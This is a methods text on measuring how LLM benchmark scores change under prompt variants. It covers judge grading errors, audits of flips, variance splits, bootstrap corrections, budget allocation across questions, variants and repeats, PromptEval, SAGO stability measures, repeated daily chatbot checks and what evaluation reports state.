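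Even an accurate judge can create many false flips. Suppose it misgrades 3% of replies and its errors are independent. If a model's correctness never changes, the judge would still record a false flip between two replies whenever it misgrades exactly one of them, which has a probability of 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%. With ten variants per question, 26% of questions would have at least one wrong grade.

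It helps to keep the judge's instruction the same throughout a test. It also helps to show the judge the seed question and its answer with every reply, because a misspelt question could confuse the judge as well as the model. Showing the seed question and answer works only when the variant keeps the seed question's meaning.

### Auditing a sample of flips

An evaluator can use the stored replies to find out how many flips are real:

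1. Draw a random sample of flips in each direction, and another sample of questions whose result did not change.
2. Check each variant without looking at the model's replies. If the answer key no longer applies, record a faulty variant and go no further with that question.
3. Have a person grade both replies without seeing the original grades or knowing which reply came from the seed. A second person should grade some of them too, to show how often people disagree.
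4. Where the person's grade differs from the grader's, record whether the script failed to read the answer, the judge misjudged it, or the judge declined to give a verdict.
5. Run the judge again on exactly the same replies. If the grade changes, the judge is unstable on that item.
6. Correct the grader, regrade every stored reply, and repeat the audit on a new sample.

Refusals by the judge need to be counted separately from wrong answers. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, a Claude Sonnet judge declined about a quarter of its requests on the relevance task, which used a medical collection. A script that treats every missing verdict as a wrong answer would lower the tested model's score because of the judge's refusals.

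The judge should also run in the same software for the audit and the full test. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%.

The sample of unchanged results matters because grading errors can hide flips as well as create them. Suppose 80 of 1,000 questions flip, and an audit of all 80 finds 12 faulty variants, 18 grading errors and 50 real flips. The evaluator might report a flip rate of 5%. But if an audit of 100 of the other 920 questions finds two flips that the grader missed, there are probably about 18 among all 920, and the true rate is nearer 7%. This estimate is rough, since finding two in 100 is consistent with anywhere from 2 to 65 missed flips, so the evaluator should audit more of the unchanged results before relying on the corrected rate.

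## Scoring the results and choosing how many runs to make

After checking the variants and the grades, the evaluator has a table of right and wrong answers. In this small example, 1 marks a correct answer and 0 an incorrect one.

| Question | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C | Variant D | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
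| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 62.5% |

Average accuracy is 62.5%. Any-correct accuracy is 100%, because the model gets every question right at least once. All-correct accuracy is 25%, because the model gets only question 1 right under all four variants. Worst-variant accuracy is also 25%, but this is a coincidence, since it is calculated from the column for variant C. Variants A and B both score 75%, although the model gets questions 3 and 4 right under only one of these two variants.

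### How much of the variation comes from the variants

Some of the zeros in the table are there because a question is hard for the model, and others because of the variant. The evaluator can separate the two by splitting the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of variants on which the model gets question $i$ right, and $\bar{Y}$ is the average over all $N$ questions, then

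$$\underbrace{\bar{Y}(1-\bar{Y})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\bar{Y}_i-\bar{Y})^2}_{\text{question difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bar{Y}_i(1-\bar{Y}_i)}_{\text{variant sensitivity}}.$$

In the example, the four questions differ from the average by 0.375, 0.125, −0.375 and −0.125, so the difficulty term is 0.078. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the second term. Question 1 therefore adds 0, questions 2 and 3 add 0.1875 each, and question 4 adds 0.25, for an average of 0.156. The brittleness share is 0.156 out of 0.234, or two thirds.

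Romanou and colleagues calculated that this share was about half for most of the open models in Brittlebench and more than about a quarter for the commercial ones.

A brittleness share can be misleading unless it is reported with the total variance. Suppose one model always gets 95 of 100 questions right and gets the other 5 right on half of their variants. Its brittleness share is 51%. A second model always gets 50 right, always gets 30 wrong and gets the other 20 right on half of their variants. Its share is 21%, although four times as many of its results depend on the variant. The commercial models in Brittlebench had less total variance than the open ones, so their shares are fractions of a smaller total.

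The shares also differed between tests, with variants accounting for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA and question difficulty accounting for most of it on the other four. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar levels on MMLU and GPQA, so robustness to surface changes is now the main difference between them. On GPQA, guessing could also increase the share from variants. If a model guessed at random on every question, no question would be harder for it than another, so nearly all of the variance would count as brittleness.

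### Separating the effect of a variant from chance

Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the wording. Its results on four variants might be 1, 0, 0 and 1, which look like sensitivity to wording. The full split of the variance has a third part for differences between identical runs:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{question}} + V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{run}}.$$

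With one run per variant, the last two parts are combined into a single number, so Romanou and colleagues describe their brittleness figures as upper limits. They assume that runs differ little when random word choice is almost off, but that assumption isn't always safe. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced a standard deviation of up to nine points in accuracy, even with random word choice off.

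Running each variant several times makes it possible to separate the effect of wording from chance. If a model is right in all three runs on one wording and in none of three on another, the wording probably caused the difference. Scores of two and one out of three could easily be chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use judge models, makes three runs for this reason.

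Even with many repeats, chance inflates any score that ignores the direction of a change. If a model has a 50% chance on a question, two sets of 20 identical runs will differ by about 13 points on average. Zhang and colleagues, who measured instability under meaningless added text, estimated this effect and subtracted it:

1. For each question, take the 20 results from runs without added text.
2. Draw from these at random, with replacement, to make a pretend baseline of 20 results and ten pretend "added text" groups of two.
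3. Calculate the scores as if the groups were real. Because every result comes from the same condition, any difference is chance.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the average from the real score.

This is a bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the data. It greatly affects worst-tail degradation, the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

| Model and test | Measured loss | Expected from chance | Corrected loss |
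|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 26.6 | 18.1 | 8.5 |

Chance accounts for half of GPT-5.5's measured loss and about two thirds of gpt-oss-120b's. The share is large because the worst tenth includes questions on which the model was merely unlucky.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use half of the runs to pick the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. This gave losses of 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 29.0 for GPT-5.4, a little higher than the bootstrap estimates. The bootstrap probably subtracts slightly too much, because on questions with a large real change, chance is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it. Even with 500 questions and 40 runs of each, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's loss runs from 5.8 to 18.4 points, so measuring the tail well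 takes many questions and runs.

### Dividing a budget between questions, variants and repeats

An evaluator who can afford 2,000 runs could ask 2,000 questions once each, or fewer questions in several variants, or repeat each run. Messing gives a general formula for comparing such designs. For one model and no judge, it reduces to

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{qv}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NVR}.$$

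SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average score. $N$ is the number of questions, $V$ is the number of variants per question, and $R$ is the number of repeats. The four variances measure how much questions differ in difficulty, how much variants differ on average, how much the effect of a variant depends on the question (the interaction), and how much identical runs differ.

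Suppose these variances are 0.08, 0.002, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Questions | Variants | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 3.1 points |

The first design does badly because it relies on one variant, which may be unusually easy or hard. Its 0.002 stays in the formula however many questions the evaluator adds. The last design has too few questions. With a budget of $B$ runs and no repeats, the best number of variants is

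$$V = \sqrt{B\,\sigma_v^2/\sigma_q^2},$$

which is about 7 here, with 286 questions and a standard error of 2.5 points. The improvement on 200 by 10 is tiny, so the evaluator does not have to hit the best design exactly.

These figures apply to a claim about new questions and new variants of the same kinds. For a claim about the model's accuracy on exactly the questions and variants in the test, only the last term matters, and the standard error for 2,000 runs is 0.5 points. A report that makes the broader claim but gives the smaller figure greatly understates the uncertainty. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of programming tests, draws the same distinction.

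It also explains when repeats are worth paying for. With only one variant per question, the question and interaction variances combine into 0.18, and the variance between runs is 0.05. Even unlimited repeats would then cut the standard error by only 12%. If new questions are free, one run each is best. If each new question costs $c_p$ and each run $c_g$, the best number of repeats is

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{0.05\,c_p}{0.18\,c_g}}.$$

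At $9 to write a question and 10 cents per run, that is five.

Nobody knows these variances before testing, so Messing recommends a small pilot that combines several questions, variants and repeats. On MMLU, a 30-question pilot led to a simple rule of using the other 170 questions before adding prompt variants. At larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of using a single prompt throughout. Asking each question three times with one prompt had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the plan.

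In Messing's MMLU data, the terms involving the prompt made up only 2.7% of the variance, while Brittlebench's share for MMLU was over half. The figures differ partly because Brittlebench describes variation in individual answers, while Messing describes uncertainty in the average, where the interaction between questions and variants shrinks quickly. In the invented example, variants and their interaction with questions make up 44% of the variance in single answers, but the interaction makes up only 7% of the squared standard error in the 200-by-10 design. Messing's four prompts were also much milder changes than typos and padding.

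When a judge model grades the outputs, most of the extra budget may need to go to grading. Messing examined 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and eight repeats raised the cost to 120 times the original and cut the error by only 5% more.

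Comparing two models takes fewer runs if both answer the same questions in the same variants, because the losses they share cancel out. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on designing ratings by language models, more generally distinguishes errors that shift every score from errors that change the order. A judge that favours one of the models causes the second kind. Only adding judges reduces this error, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that adding questions does not.

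The number of repeats also depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) repeatedly asked chatbots to recommend brands and measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. One run distinguished combinations of model and question with a reliability of 0.84. When the task was to distinguish five wordings of one question put to Gemini, five runs reached only 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. The best estimate was that 56 runs would be enough, but the data were too weak to settle on any number.

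### Estimating many variants from few runs

Testing 100 prompt templates on 1,000 questions takes 100,000 runs. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates the scores of all the templates from a small part of the table. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer to question $j$ with template $i$ is

$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

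where $\theta_i$ is higher for templates that suit the model and $\beta_j$ is higher for harder questions. With $\theta = 1$, the model has an 82% chance on a question with $\beta = -0.5$ and a 27% chance on one with $\beta = 2$.

PromptEval spreads the runs evenly by repeatedly picking a template with the fewest runs so far and pairing it with one of the least-used questions. With 2,000 runs, each template gets 20 questions and each question appears with two templates. PromptEval then estimates $\theta$ and $\beta$ from these results, predicts the missing ones, and averages the real and predicted results for each template. Here, 98% of the results in each average are predicted. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated how scores were distributed across 100 templates using about as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full.

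The method works best for average scores. In its formula, a template can make every question easier or every question harder, but it cannot help one and harm another. The formula therefore cannot reproduce the table at the start of this section, where moving from variant A to variant B changes the answer to question 3 from right to wrong and the answer to question 4 from wrong to right. This makes PromptEval a poor way to find flips or estimate all-correct accuracy. The simplest version also becomes unreliable with very few runs, because it estimates a separate number for each template and each question. PromptEval covers only the templates in the pool, so estimates for 100 layouts of a prompt do not measure the effect of misspelling.

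*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) saves runs in a different way, by predicting a model's full score from a small set of questions chosen using earlier models' results. Its tests suggest that this also works across prompt templates. But Zhang and colleagues found that fragile questions differ from model to model, so a subset that represents earlier models well can predict a new model's average score and still miss its weak spots.

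### Which score suits which use

| Use | Main score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting accuracy for ordinary users | Average, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs | The weights may be wrong or out of date |
| Promising adequate service to every group | Worst-variant accuracy | The lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low |
| Letting an agent act without review | All-correct accuracy or pass^k | The score falls as the evaluator adds variants or attempts |
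| Offering several answers that the user can check | Any-correct accuracy or pass@k | Lucky guesses raise the score |
| Finding what to fix | Flips in each direction and worst-tail loss | Chance looks like sensitivity |
| Choosing between models | Difference on the same questions and variants | A different mix of variants may reverse it |

Chance tends to make measured worst-variant accuracy too low. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten variants, and the evaluator tests each variant on a separate set of 100 questions. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 74% on average. The evaluator can correct for this by testing the worst variant again on new questions and reporting the second result.

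Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reporting percentiles of the scores instead of the extremes when there are many templates. The median describes typical performance. The 95th percentile is roughly what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile suits a consumer product whose users know little about prompting. The 5th percentile reflects the experience of the unluckiest 5% of users only if people use the templates equally often.

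A product may need two scores. For a homework helper, the weighted average predicts how many answers will be wrong, while worst-variant accuracy shows whether pupils who write in dialect get much worse service. Humanity's First Exam requires 16 correct answers for each family of easy questions, which suits an unsupervised agent better than a homework helper whose pupils can ask again.

### Changes that a right-or-wrong score misses

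Two correct answers can differ in length, tone, emphasis or apparent confidence. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, published in October, proposed a set of measures called SAGO for changes of this kind. They tested 11 models on prompts from six datasets, varying politeness, spacing, punctuation, capitals, length and sentence form, and measured four things:

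- the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text
- the wording and meaning of its reply
- its confidence, judged from the probabilities it gave to each token
- mirroring, which means copying a feature of the prompt, such as its length or rudeness

For each prompt $i$, SAGO rescales the changes so that 0 means no change and 1 is the largest expected, then takes their root mean square over the set of variants $\mathcal{V}$:

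$$s(i) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \Delta(i,v)^2}.$$

Squaring stops increases and decreases from cancelling out. The table shows average scores for five of the models.

| Model | Change in wording | Change in meaning | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
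| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.520 | 0.080 | 0.441 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.837 | 0.178 | 0.384 |

GPT-5.4's answers were the most consistent in meaning, although Gemini's wording varied the least. Consistent meaning matters more for most products, and Omar and colleagues accept that a change in wording may be a harmless paraphrase. A developer may also want the model to mirror the question, since a short question often deserves a short answer. A model can look steady on one measure and unsteady on another. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 0.154 on one measure of confidence, more than ten times as high as any of the eight open models.

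None of these scores depends on whether the answer is right, so they can only supplement accuracy. SAGO also compares the reply to each altered prompt with a single reply to the original, and doesn't subtract the differences that would appear between identical runs. SAGO turned off random word choice, but commercial services can still give different replies to the same prompt.

The study used only 16 prompts from each dataset. Omar and colleagues checked this number by drawing random samples of 4 to 128 prompts from TruthfulQA. For five of their six measures, the estimates were about as steady with 16 prompts as with 128. That supports using 16 to measure typical behaviour, but they warn that detecting rare or worst-case failures may require more. If a problem affects 5% of prompts, a sample of 16 has a 44% chance of missing it.

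Sixteen prompts are also a small sample for comparing datasets. Gemini's wording score was 0.226 on one dataset and 0.411 on another, but scores varied so much from prompt to prompt that the gap is less than two standard errors. Omar and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset can reverse the ranking of models, but some of those reversals could be due to chance.

### Repeating the test on different days

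Twenty runs in one afternoon will probably use the same version of the model and find the same web pages. A user who asks again next week may get a different version, different search results or both. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

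Full Fact judged the chatbots on five criteria: accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, balance on civic questions, and consistency, meaning whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Many answers were accurate, and Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. In one, a model abandoned a coherent answer. Full Fact describes more weaknesses that a test of consistency alone would have missed, such as presenting an old policy as current or applying one UK nation's rules to all four.

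When a test repeats the same questions every day, its answer key needs to show the dates on which each answer is correct. If the government changes a benefit rate on Monday, a chatbot should be marked correct for giving the old rate on Sunday and the new one on Monday, but wrong for giving the old rate from Monday on.

Running each question several times a day also helps to distinguish a real change from chance. If a model is right in six of ten runs on both Sunday and Monday, running it only once each day could easily produce a right answer one day and a wrong one the next by chance. If it is right in nine of ten runs on Sunday and two of ten on Monday, something has probably changed in the model, its search results or the facts.

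### What a report must state

Companies often dispute results by arguing that the evaluator tested the wrong thing. In August 2026, after Full Fact published errors that chatbots had made about false claims online, Google replied that the charity had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel that few people use. Google also said that the same claims were "consistently debunked" when it tried them on the Gemini website. Full Fact's difficulty was that it could not tell which versions people were using in apps or online. An evaluator cannot always solve that problem, but a report can state exactly what the evaluator tested. It should give:

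- the model's exact version, the dates of the runs and whether they went through an app or a developer interface
- the settings for reasoning, random word choice, answer length and web search
- where the questions came from, and which models helped to write or filter them
- each kind of variant, its severity, the number per question and the share that the audit found faulty
- the number of runs per variant, and any correction for chance
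- the grading method and its error rate, with refusals and unreadable replies counted separately
- accuracy on the original wording, the average, the worst variant, all-correct accuracy and the flips in each direction
- an interval for the main score, and whether it covers only this test or also new questions and variants

For the 200-by-10 design above, the main result might read: "Average accuracy was 63%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 68% for new questions and variants of the same kinds. Accuracy was 70% on the original wording and 55% with letters swapped in a tenth of the words. The model answered 19% of the questions correctly in all ten versions. We ran each version once, so some of the changes between right and wrong answers are due to chance."

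Publishing the result of every run, labeled by question and variant, lets readers calculate whichever score suits their use. If the questions have to stay secret, the evaluator can still publish the table of results as ones and zeros.
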